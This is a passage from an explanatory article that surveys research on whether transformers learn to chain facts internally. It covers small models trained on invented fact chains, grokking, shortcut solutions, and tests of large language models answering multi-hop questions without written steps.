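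This still doesn't isolate the effect of complexity, because even with equal numbers of sequences, the model has much less evidence for each entry of the third-order table. In a sequence of 300 symbols from a three-symbol alphabet, each symbol occurs about 100 times, but each run of three symbols occurs only about 11 times.

A cleaner experiment would use two rules that apply equally often, predict the next token equally well and have the same number of entries to learn. One rule would require a single lookup, based on the previous token, and the other would require two. If the two-lookup rule still took longer to learn, frequency could not be the reason. Increasing that rule's share of the training data until the model learned both at the same speed would then show how much extra data the second lookup requires. Distance would have to be tested separately, for example with a one-lookup rule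 that depends on a token far back.

Barez and colleagues also consider controlled changes to the training data the strongest kind of evidence, but note that such experiments are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive. One exception they cite compared models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on 550 billion tokens filtered in a different way. It studied the removal of hazardous knowledge, not the order of learning.

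### What the finished model uses

A model can learn a pattern first and later follow it less closely. In Pythia 1B, the predictions of the bigram subnetwork have a 0.99 correlation with bigrams, while those of the full trained model have a correlation of only 0.63.

The model still needs the subnetwork. When Chang and Bergen removed bigram subnetworks from trained models, the loss rose sharply, and the models produced text that repeated a single frequent token. Removing the same number of random weights, distributed across the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. Later computations apparently build on the early bigram predictions, so a pattern can remain necessary even when it no longer determines the answer.

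Agreement with n-grams is also weak evidence that a model relies on them. Michaelov and colleagues found that a word's frequency, its n-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context explain up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that models give to words. But even an ideal predictor would match n-gram predictions much of the time, because common continuations are often correct. The three measures also correlate with one another. To find out which cue a model uses, researchers need to either test it on cases where the cues predict different words or change the model's internals.

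Deora and colleagues trained transformers on equal numbers of first-order and third-order chains. These models used bigram counts on new first-order sequences and four-symbol counts on new third-order ones, so learning the simpler statistic didn't prevent them from using the longer one where it was needed. But transformers trained only on third-order chains didn't switch to bigram counts on first-order sequences.

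They also tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, with example inputs made of bits. When the examples fitted both "copy the first bit" and "take the majority of three other bits", GPT-4 mostly followed the simpler copying rule on new inputs where the two rules gave different answers. Its answers matched the majority rule more often when the examples fitted only that rule.

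## Small transformers trained on chains of facts

When a model is trained on natural text, nobody knows exactly which facts it has seen, how often it saw them, or whether a test question already appeared with its answer. Training a small transformer from scratch on invented facts removes this uncertainty, because the experimenters choose every fact and question. They can then test whether length itself makes a chain harder to learn.

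### Two, three and four hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) invented 500 people and 20 relations such as "instructor" and "advisor". They divided the people into five ordered groups of 100. Each relation links a person in one group to one random person in the next, so a chain of up to four relations that starts in the first group has exactly one answer. The training data contain a profile of each person, with facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", and questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with only the final answer. The test questions combine the same facts in new ways.

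There are 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions. The training set contained half of them, and Yao and colleagues call this number, 20,000, the base budget. A 12-layer transformer with random initial weights then answered 99.9% of the test questions correctly. Longer chains took far more questions:

| hops | possible questions | smallest training set with over 80% accuracy | share of possible questions | accuracy with half as many |
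|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 (1 × base) | 50% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 (10 × base) | 25% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16 million | 2 million (100 × base) | 12.5% | 6.3% |

Guessing among the 100 possible answers would score 1%. The factor of ten per hop is rough, because Yao and colleagues tested only a few sizes. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, three hops took 5 times the base budget and four hops took 20 times. Larger models, with up to 770 million weights, needed the same multiples there.

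These figures are numbers of distinct questions, not training steps. All the three-hop runs lasted 20,000 steps. The model trained on 400,000 questions reached 100% accuracy by step 5,000, when a model trained on 200,000 was still at about 10%.

The model learns single facts from the profiles, such as that Robert is Jennifer's instructor, but not how to find Robert partway through a question and then look up Robert's teacher in a later layer. These chains may therefore not be much easier to learn than parity, even though the profiles give each fact its own training signal.

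### Combinations and length

Going from two hops to four doubles the number of facts in a question, but it raises the number of possible relation sequences from 400 to 160,000. To separate the two effects, Yao and colleagues kept four hops and limited the relations that could appear in the first two positions. When each of these positions allowed only one relation, the base budget was enough. As they allowed more relations, the required budget rose quickly. They conclude that most of the increase in the required budget comes from the number of combinations, and little of it from the number of facts in the chain.

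The arithmetic supports this. Fixing the first two relations leaves 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible questions, as in the two-hop task, and the base budget again covers half of them. The four-hop task then needs no more data than the two-hop task.

However, fixing the relations may also shorten the chain. If the first two relations never change, each of the 100 starting people, such as Jennifer, always leads to the same person, and the model could store that result as a single lookup. Greenblatt's "17th US president" loses a hop in the same way. Yao and colleagues examined the internal steps of only a model trained on unrestricted questions, so it is unclear whether the restricted model still performed four lookups.

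### Lookups in successive layers

Yao and colleagues first used probing to find out how the unrestricted model answered four-hop questions. They trained linear classifiers to identify the people in the chain from the model's internal values. The classifiers could identify all of them only at the last token before the answer.

A classifier can find information that the model itself doesn't use, so the researchers also used activation patching. They ran the model on one question and replaced its internal values at one layer with those from another question that differed in only one person along the chain. Then they measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Changing the first intermediate person had the largest effect in layer 1, changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in higher layers. The model therefore appears to look up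 one person after another from its lower layers to its higher ones.

Shallower models had trouble with longer chains. In the smaller world, with training sets that were large enough for the 12-layer model, accuracy was:

| hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

Yao and colleagues also prove that the number of layers L must grow in proportion to the number of hops k, at least for some sets of relations:

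L ≥ k / (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits per value, d is the width of the model and H is the number of attention heads per layer. The proof assumes that the positions the model attends to don't depend on the person in the question. For the 12-layer model with 16-bit values, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the bound places no real limit on chains of four. The evidence that these models need more layers for more hops comes from experiments.

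### Starting with shorter chains

Yao and colleagues trained a model with a curriculum that started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions, and finally four-hop ones. This reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000. The curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, about a ninth as many as without the curriculum.

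Mixing the same shorter questions in from the start helped much less. Accuracy was only 7.2% with a million four-hop questions plus the shorter ones, though in the smaller world mixing halved the number of four-hop questions needed. In the theorems on k-fold composition, an unordered mixture works about as well as a curriculum, so the order must matter here for a reason those theorems don't cover.

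Patching at different points in training suggests that without a curriculum, the model had to learn most of the chain at once, since the first three lookups all appeared at around step 17,000. With a curriculum, each lookup appeared in the stage that first required it and built on the earlier ones. Even with the curriculum, the required training budget grew with the number of hops, to twice the base budget for three hops and five times for four.

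### Grokking

A model can also learn to combine facts long after it has memorised its training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 entities, together with 273,600 two-hop facts that follow from them. After about 14,000 steps the model had learned over 99% of the training data, but its accuracy on new two-hop facts had not risen above 9.2%. It kept rising with further training and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

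Memorised answers aren't a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, because they fail even on fresh data from the same source. But like shortcuts, they leave little training error to push the model toward the core feature, so it is unclear why the model changes at all after memorising them.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give an explanation based on weight decay, the penalty on large weights. With a penalty of strength α, training minimises

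total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × sum of squared weights

Suppose the network contains two circuits, or internal mechanisms for producing an answer. One has memorised the training examples and the other computes the general rule. Both give the right answers in training. More confident answers would lower the prediction loss further but require larger weights. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it reaches a given confidence with small weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorising circuit. Test accuracy then rises even though training accuracy was already perfect.

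A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a general rule already covers it. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the dataset grows, and should be more efficient than the rule only below some critical size. Varma and colleagues tested this with one-layer transformers that learned to add numbers modulo 113, where the sum starts again at 0 after 112. Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights to reach the same confidence on larger datasets, while networks that had learned the rule did not.

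The theory also predicted that a network could lose the rule again. Varma and colleagues took networks with perfect test accuracy and continued training them on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero, which they called "ungrokking". The strength of the weight decay did not affect this critical size. In at least six of 200 new runs near the critical size, test accuracy rose late and was still only partial at the end.

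Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has a similar preference of its own. The bigger gap for the question of shortcuts is that the theory explains why the general circuit eventually dominates, but assumes that this circuit develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues produced the delay in their simulation by giving the general circuit a smaller starting weight, and they list the real cause of the delay as an open problem.

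### The ratio of combined facts to single facts

Wang and colleagues found that the total amount of data made little difference to grokking in their task. When they added entities but kept nine two-hop facts for each single-hop fact, the delay between memorising and generalising stayed about the same, measured in passes over the data. The delay shrank when they raised the ratio of two-hop to single-hop facts.

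This is consistent with the efficiency account if we count the facts each model has to store. In the run with 273,600 two-hop facts, a model that memorises everything has to store 313,600 facts. A model that chains lookups stores each of the 40,000 single facts at most twice, once for each hop, so it needs no more than 80,000. Doubling the number of entities doubles both totals, but raising the ratio of two-hop to single facts increases only the memorising model's total. In modular addition, by contrast, every extra example adds only to what the memorising circuit has to store, so the size of the dataset matters there.

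At a ratio of 18, the model reached 96.7% accuracy on new two-hop facts before it had finished fitting the training data. But at that ratio the training set contained about 95% of all possible two-hop facts, so this is a weak test of generalisation. Ordinary text probably has a very low ratio. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes work which found that the ratio in natural text collections is often too low to trigger the change, and that adding synthetic two-hop facts can raise it enough.

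### Facts that appear only on their own

Wang and colleagues kept 5% of the single facts out of every two-hop training example. The model learned these facts but never combined them with one another, even after 2 million training steps.

They traced this failure to where the model stores its facts. The lower layers look up the first fact and produce the entity in the middle of the chain, called the bridge entity. The upper layers then look up the second fact. A standard transformer has separate weights in each layer, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second hop. Training creates such a copy only for facts that appear as the second hop of some training example. The model could already find the bridge entity before grokking, but the second lookup developed later.

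In a comparison task, the model had to judge, for example, which of two people is older, after learning the age of each. It again generalised only through grokking, but this time it could also compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. The two ages don't depend on each other, so the model looked up both in the same lower layers and needed only one copy of each fact. In a harder version, the training data omitted some of the values and gave only comparisons with other entities. The model still reached 99.3% accuracy and had inferred most of the missing values.

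Composition and comparison both use two facts, but in composition the second lookup needs the result of the first. The contrast between the two tasks is good evidence that sequential dependence alone can cause difficulty, although the difficulty comes from where the facts are stored, not from a weak early gradient.

### The identity bridge

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, propose another reason for the failure. In the usual training data, Robert is the answer to one question and the subject of another, and nothing requires the network to represent him in the same way in both roles. They therefore added "zero-hop" examples, in which the model sees a bridge entity such as Robert and has to repeat it. The rest of the training data was single facts, with no two-hop examples. When there was only one possible first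 relation, the trained model answered two-hop questions with nearly perfect accuracy.

But the models did not achieve this by performing two lookups. Lin, Chen and Xu analysed a simplified model in which every token of the question adds a fixed amount to the score of each possible answer. For subject a, relations r₁ and r₂, and candidate answer c, the score is

score(c) = W[a, c] + W[r₁, c] + W[r₂, c]

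This model can't do one lookup after another. Training on the zero-hop examples makes the bridge entity give high scores to both itself and its own answer. Gradient descent favours weights in which different tokens share such patterns, so the subject, which already gives a high score to the bridge entity, also comes to give one to the final answer. Lin, Chen and Xu prove that the simplified model then answers every two-hop question correctly when there is only one first relation, and that it fails without the zero-hop examples.

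Adding separate scores works less well as the number of first relations grows, because each subject then has several possible final answers and the sum generally can't select the one that belongs to the relation in the question. Accuracy fell steadily as Lin, Chen and Xu raised the number of first relations from one to nine, both in the simplified model and in standard transformers of several designs. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay improved the results and brought the model's representation of "Jennifer's instructor" closer to that of Robert, which is what a real two-step solution would need.

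Pretrained language models showed signs of the same direct link. After fine-tuning on single facts, they gave a higher probability to an author's birthplace when prompted with text like "the novel was born in the city of", which leaves out the author.

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a change to the data that works in a harder setting with 200 entities and 20 relations. They trained the model on each single fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the relation to the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. After long training, a standard transformer combined held-out facts correctly. It needed both the two-hop training examples and the new format for all facts, and failed when only the held-out facts appeared in the new format. The zero-hop examples of Lin, Chen and Xu didn't work here either. A standard transformer can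 thus learn to combine such facts, but the original training data did not require it to.

### Using the same layers repeatedly

If the problem is that each layer has its own copy of the facts, a model that reuses the same layers should avoid it. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* with recurrent-depth transformers, which feed their output back through the same block of layers. On the task of Wang and colleagues, a four-layer block never learned to combine the held-out facts when used once, but did when used twice. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which does the same amount of computation as the block used twice, did not learn to combine them. The recurrent models first memorised the training data, then generalised to new combinations of familiar facts, and finally learned to combine the held-out facts. When the block was used four times,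 this last stage came after about 10,000 passes over the data, compared with about 100 for memorisation.

Kohli and colleagues then trained models on longer chains, adding the next length whenever accuracy reached 95%. One model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops. After that, each additional hop took about 8,000 steps or fewer, up to at least 19 hops. Most of this model's training went into finding a rule that it could apply repeatedly. If difficulty depended on the number of hops, the later ones should have taken the most training.

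The number of possible questions also stopped mattering much. Kohli and colleagues used 15,000 training questions for each chain length, although 200 entities and 10 relations allow 2 trillion ten-hop questions. Yao and colleagues had found that the data needed rose steeply with every hop, but they used ordinary transformers and a shorter curriculum. Recurrence seems to explain part of the difference, since under the same curriculum, ordinary transformers with 8 to 24 layers learned shorter chains than recurrent models of equal effective depth.

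Some recurrent models trained on chains of up to 12 hops also solved 19-hop chains when Kohli and colleagues ran them for more passes. Too many passes made the answers worse, a problem known as overthinking.

### Reading only the end of the chain

In an earlier version of this experiment, the model learned to predict the final entity from the end of the sequence and largely ignored where the chain began. That version had seemed far more successful, because models trained on up to 40 hops did well on chains of 80. Kohli and colleagues found the shortcut when they patched the internal values of a model on a 60-hop example and saw that the answer depended mostly on the last few relations.

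Such a shortcut can work when a relation maps many entities to the same one, or exists for only some entities. Each further relation then narrows the possible answers, whatever the starting entity. Kohli and colleagues removed the shortcut by making every relation a permutation, so 200 different starting entities always lead to 200 different answers. All the results on long chains above come from this corrected version.

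Yao and colleagues used relations that weren't permutations, so their data could allow the same trick. But their chains were short. With 100 people per group, four random relations lead two different starting people to the same answer only about 4% of the time. Patching also showed that the model used the people along the whole chain.

### Adding up the numbers

Arithmetic allows a similar shortcut. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b. The training problems had up to five steps. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the model solved all problems of up to five steps, 99% of six-step problems and nearly 90% of seven-step ones. Patching showed that it calculated each intermediate result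 and passed it on to the next step.

When the training problems listed their steps in random order, the model did much worse, even on test problems whose steps were in the right order. Its accuracy depended strongly on how many steps subtracted a variable from a number, as in b = 3 − a:

| steps in the problem | none | one | two | three | four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 83% | 35% | – | – |
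| 4 | 100% | 33% | 8% | 12% | – |
| 5 | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

Guessing would score about 4%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model ignored the variables and just added and subtracted the numbers in order. This works in the first example, where 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9 is the correct value of c. If the second step is b = 3 − a instead, c is −1, or 22 modulo 23, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The model trained on ordered steps did not have this weakness.

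The paper's title claims more than this evidence supports. Lin and colleagues also count the model trained on ordered steps as a shortcut learner, because it relied on each variable coming from the step just before and never had to search for it. The model would fail on shuffled steps, so it depends on a regularity in the training data. But it also carried out the calculation one step at a time, so a network can perform a genuine multi-step computation and still rely on a shortcut to decide which steps to perform.

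### Shallow solutions that are exact

Adding up all the numbers at once gives the correct answer if each number has the right sign. A number's sign changes once for every later step that subtracts a variable containing it. With b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 each change sign once, which correctly gives 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1. A network that counted these changes could therefore solve every ordered problem without calculating any intermediate value.

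The same idea applies to any finite automaton, a system with a fixed number of states in which each input symbol acts as a table from old states to new ones. With the doubling construction from k-fold composition, a network can combine these tables in ten rounds to get the exact final state after 1,024 symbols. Liu and colleagues studied solutions of this kind in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022). Redman, Johnson and Robinson report in *Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (2026) that this work proved that such solutions always exist for certain tasks, and that shallow transformers can learn them even where a task seems to require one step after another. A "shortcut" in this sense takes fewer sequential steps than the automaton itself, and may or may not fail under new conditions.

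Redman and colleagues compared BERT, a transformer with separate weights in each layer, with ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer. Each task presented a chain of clauses in shuffled order, and each clause either switched a state or left it unchanged. After training on chains of four clauses, both models predicted the state correctly at the fourth. On longer chains, BERT's accuracy was at chance for the fifth and sixth clauses, while ALBERT's was much higher.

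Redman and colleagues then trained the models on two more tasks with the same structure but different symbols. ALBERT reached high accuracy faster with each new task. BERT benefited less from its earlier training, and one of its four runs failed to learn the new tasks. Both models forgot the old tasks almost completely. In smaller versions, keeping 1% of the old examples in the training data largely prevented this.

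The clearest difference appeared when a test required combining symbols from separate tasks. Gradually mixing the tasks during training made a small ALBERT about as accurate as training on the full task from the start. A small BERT stayed below that level, which suggests that its early solution kept it from learning a better one. This resembles premise 4 of the shortcut argument, but the obstacle here remained even after the data changed. The attention patterns fit this reading, since ALBERT attended mostly to the preceding clause and BERT to a single token in the first clause. Redman and colleagues didn't intervene on these patterns, so they can't say whether the patterns caused the difference.

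The first of these tasks can also be solved exactly in parallel, for chains of any length, by checking whether the number of switches so far is even or odd. BERT's solution failed at the fifth clause, so BERT had learned something narrower that happened to fit chains of four.

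## Large language models answering without written steps

Small transformers learn to chain facts when doing so helps them predict their training data. Chaining helps much less with ordinary text, where most facts appear on their own. To test whether large language models learn the skill anyway, researchers ask them to answer immediately, without first writing out the intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought.

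### What a correct answer can hide

A correct answer to a two-step question is weak evidence that a model performed both steps. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" takes two lookups, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. But the song and Ono appear together in many articles, so a model could learn to go directly from one to the other. On other questions, it could name a common answer, such as the United States when asked for a country, and often be right.

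A wrong answer can also be misleading, because the model may lack one of the facts, so researchers ask about each fact separately. The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it answers the separate question about each fact correctly.

SOCRATES, a test set from 2024, attempts to remove the spurious successes. It leaves out questions whose first entity and answer might have occurred together in training text, and questions that a model could answer by guessing. On the rest, when the best models could recall the separate facts, they combined them about 80% of the time if the bridge entity (the one in the middle) was a country, but only about 5% of the time if it was a year. Both kinds of question take two lookups, so the number of steps can't explain the difference.

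Such filtering is never complete. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) notes that an entire training corpus is hard to search, so memorised answers may explain some successes. It also cites an analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, that found circuits for both real two-hop reasoning and the shortcut. Because a model can have both, its score doesn't show which one produced a given answer.

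### Two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing 693 two-fact chains, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", where Showing is a city. For 450 chains, the training data contained both single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. The test consisted of the two-hop questions about those 243 chains.

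After fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model), four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, could state the individual facts and combine them in written steps. Without written steps, all four did no better than chance. For two of the models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the loss on the correct answers. It was almost the same as the loss on randomly shuffled answers, although even a slight preference for the right city would have lowered it.

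The facts in these 243 chains, like those that Wang and colleagues kept out of every two-hop example, may be stored in the wrong layers for a second lookup. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training the first fact of each chain into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, so that the model could look them up in the right order, but accuracy didn't improve. They already had reason to doubt this explanation, because facts scattered randomly across the layers would be in the right order about half the time, and accuracy should then have been around 50%.

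A second intervention tried to train the model to work out the bridge entity by adding a loss term that pushed its internal values at the end of a phrase like "Russ's spouse" toward Hay. The model learned to do this on the training questions but not on new ones, and accuracy again stayed at chance.

Accuracy did rise above chance when both facts of a chain were in the same training document, and when both were in the prompt. In the first case, however, the model may not be doing two lookups. If "Showing" regularly follows "Russ" in a document, the model can learn a direct link between them, and Balesni and colleagues suggest this happened.

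The most informative success came from pairing an invented fact with a natural one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 about 20 facts at a time, such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and then asked who created that person's favourite language, which required the model to know Scala's creator from its original training. Across 17 sets, it recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. No document could have linked the invented person to Scala's creator, so these answers required combining the two facts.

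Balesni and colleagues titled the first version of their paper *The Two-Hop Curse*. In the revised version, they warn that failures at two-hop reasoning may result from artificial experiments, and that successes on natural facts may result from shortcuts.

### Being able to say a fact and being able to use it

Balesni and colleagues find it surprising that a model can combine an invented fact with a natural one but not two invented facts, and they don't explain the difference. Like Lin, Chen and Xu, they point to the bridge entity's two roles, as the output of the first lookup and the input to the second, to explain the failure itself. Training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the model to produce the word "Hay", but the internal values that help produce a word may be useless as input to a second lookup.

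Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested this idea by changing facts that models already knew. For example, fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and the test asks who the head of state of that person's country is. On 213 such questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 54% of the time with the original facts and 30% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. In 25% to 56% of the wrong answers after fine-tuning, depending on the model and method, the model did the first lookup and stopped, giving the bridge entity, such as "Japan", where the question asked for a person.

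To find out which step had failed, Shi recorded the model's internal values as it processed the new country's name in a neutral sentence. He then copied them into the two-hop question at the phrase describing the country, in a layer where the second lookup still used that phrase, and changed nothing else in the model. On questions phrased as sentences to complete, accuracy rose from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to about 55%. The second lookup therefore still worked, but fine-tuning had not given it a usable input.

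Shi then built this requirement into the training. If h stands for the model's internal values at a phrase like "her country of citizenship", and e for the values when the original model reads "Japan", the added loss is

‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where ‖·‖ is the length of a list of numbers treated as a vector. A further term keeps the facts about other people unchanged. With both terms, accuracy rose from 30% to 71%, without any two-hop training examples. Two other models improved from 30% to 62% and 63%.

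The ordinary loss on a single fact rewards the model for outputting "Japan", and changes near the output are enough to achieve that. It doesn't reward making "her country" look like Japan in the middle layers. In terms of the staircase functions, the model gets no partial credit for the intermediate result that the next step needs. The two loss terms that Balesni and colleagues had tried didn't provide that credit either. One rewarded values from which the output layer could produce the bridge word, and the other rewarded similarity to the word's input code. In Shi's tests, neither improved on ordinary fine-tuning.

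The same problem affects facts from a model's original training. When Shi copied the values for the correct country into the unmodified Qwen model, its accuracy on sentence completions rose from 51% to 68%. This fits earlier work on models' internals. According to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), that work found that higher layers often don't use a bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly.

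But the second fact was natural in all of Shi's tests, so those tests don't explain why accuracy stays at chance with two invented facts. Balesni and colleagues mention other explanations that they didn't test. Each of their bridge entities appeared in two single facts and one two-hop fact, and Wang and colleagues had found that a low ratio of two-hop to single facts delays generalisation. Balesni and colleagues' extra loss terms rewarded the model for finding the bridge entity but not for using it. Fine-tuning on a few hundred chains may also store facts differently from training on a large and varied corpus.

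### Two hops in seven sentences

A model can fail at two-hop questions because it has trouble retrieving facts from its weights or chaining lookups at all. Putting the facts in the prompt removes the first difficulty. Allen-Zhu (2025) did this in *Physics of Language Models* with 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion weights, trained from scratch on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of web text. The prompt gives three people's birth years, for example "Ann was born in 1987", and then matches each of three other people to one of the first three, for example "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model must then complete "Bob was born in the year of".

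Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. Every type of model scored within 5 percentage points of that, except the transformers with 8 billion weights, which reached about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu spread 500 tokens of unrelated text between the statements. When the prompt stated the person's birth year directly, all the models were right at least 99% of the time. They had therefore learned single lookups almost perfectly before making much progress on questions that required two.

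This is good evidence that a second lookup is hard to learn from ordinary text. But it doesn't support premise 4 of the shortcut argument, that a learned shortcut slows the learning of the core feature, because the experiment didn't compare training data with and without simple cues that predict the answer. The prompts here contain no such cue, since the three years are equally likely.

The models' size was probably not the obstacle. Allen-Zhu tested transformers with fewer than 100 million weights on an artificial task that also requires several lookups in the prompt. He reports that they quickly become almost perfect when trained on many examples, though these transformers have an added component that mixes each token with its neighbours. He recommends including two-hop examples in the training data well before the model has trained on a trillion tokens, so that it can develop the skill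 while it is still acquiring most of its knowledge.

More training on ordinary text may also be enough. In experiments by Balesni and colleagues, Llama 3 8B Instruct, which was trained on roughly 15 times as many tokens, did combine facts from the prompt, even with ten irrelevant chains alongside the relevant one. But it had also been trained further after its initial training on text, so the number of tokens may not be the reason.

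### Two, three and four hops with natural facts

In January 2026 Greenblatt tested much larger models on facts they already knew. His questions, like the one about Tesla, chain facts that are unlikely to appear together. In most of them, the first step is to find a number, such as the age at which someone died, the atomic number of an element or the number of representatives a US state has. That number, X, then identifies an element, the Xth state to join the union, or the winner of an award in the year 1900 + X. Longer chains continue to the state's motto or the winner's year of birth.

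Greenblatt chose templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%. He applied the same rule to the intermediate values. The best scores he found for three of the models were:

| model | 2 hops | 3 hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

All the models were at or near chance on four-hop questions. If each extra hop had reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by the same proportion, it would still have answered about 19% of them correctly. Its accuracy may have fallen further because it ran out of layers for the later lookups or had never learned to chain that many, but the longer questions also used different combinations of facts.

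Gemini's figures are somewhat uncertain because its developers provide no way to switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. This unusual format may have lowered the scores. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service reporting it, which would have raised them.

Results also depended on the choice of facts. On facts that Greenblatt considered better known, Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. Newer models did not always do better, as Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5.

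A related test separates the number of facts a question requires from the number of sequential steps. Models first had to add two numbers that they could look up at the same time, such as the atomic number of one element and the age at which someone died. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right, but its accuracy was 7.3% when it also had to name the element whose atomic number equalled the sum. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The second version did not include atomic numbers among the numbers to add, so the questions were not identical. Adding a lookup that depended on the sum thus reduced accuracy far more than adding a second fact that the model could retrieve in parallel.

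Greenblatt also put the facts for each hop in the prompt as tables. When he repeated the question and the tables several times, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. Much of its difficulty with natural questions therefore came from retrieving facts from its weights partway through a chain.

### Filler tokens

The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 depended on adding meaningless text, called filler tokens, after the question. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300:

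| model | 2 hops, without filler | 2 hops, with filler | 3 hops, without filler | 3 hops, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

Repeating the question several times helped about as much.

Filler tokens contain no information, and the model doesn't write them, so they can't work like a chain of thought. They add positions, which the model processes in every layer, and this gives it more parallel computation. But information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones, so filler can't increase the number of lookups an ordinary transformer can do in sequence. The gain from filler suggests that these models sometimes had enough layers for the chain already. They may have used the extra positions for more attempts at retrieving the same facts, but nobody has shown this.

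### GPT-6 Astra

The models in Greenblatt's test are no longer current. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does much more without written steps. It scored 100% on a task with chains of up to ten lookups, compared with 63% for GPT-5.5, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. That task is an abstract reasoning test, so the perfect score may not carry over to chains of facts from memory.

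An informal test of such chains shows a large improvement but also a clear limit. The question asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one whose name a certain city's international airport bears. Each version identifies the city less directly than the one before:

| how the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol (its predecessor) |
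|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

The percentages come from only 20 or 50 attempts at a single question, so their exact values are not reliable. But Astra has almost certainly learned where Einstein was born, and it still lost most of its accuracy when the question also required that fact.

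Researchers also summarise the ability to answer without written steps as a time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covered 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026. The horizon had doubled about once a year and reached roughly three minutes. The median forecast was that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and the researchers expected about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

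Astra's horizon is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, but this estimate is uncertain because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where Astra starts to fail. The researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would score zero on them. This reduced the estimate for short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra had nearly perfect scores, the estimate was 9 minutes. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute puts the horizon for competition mathematics at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. It notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

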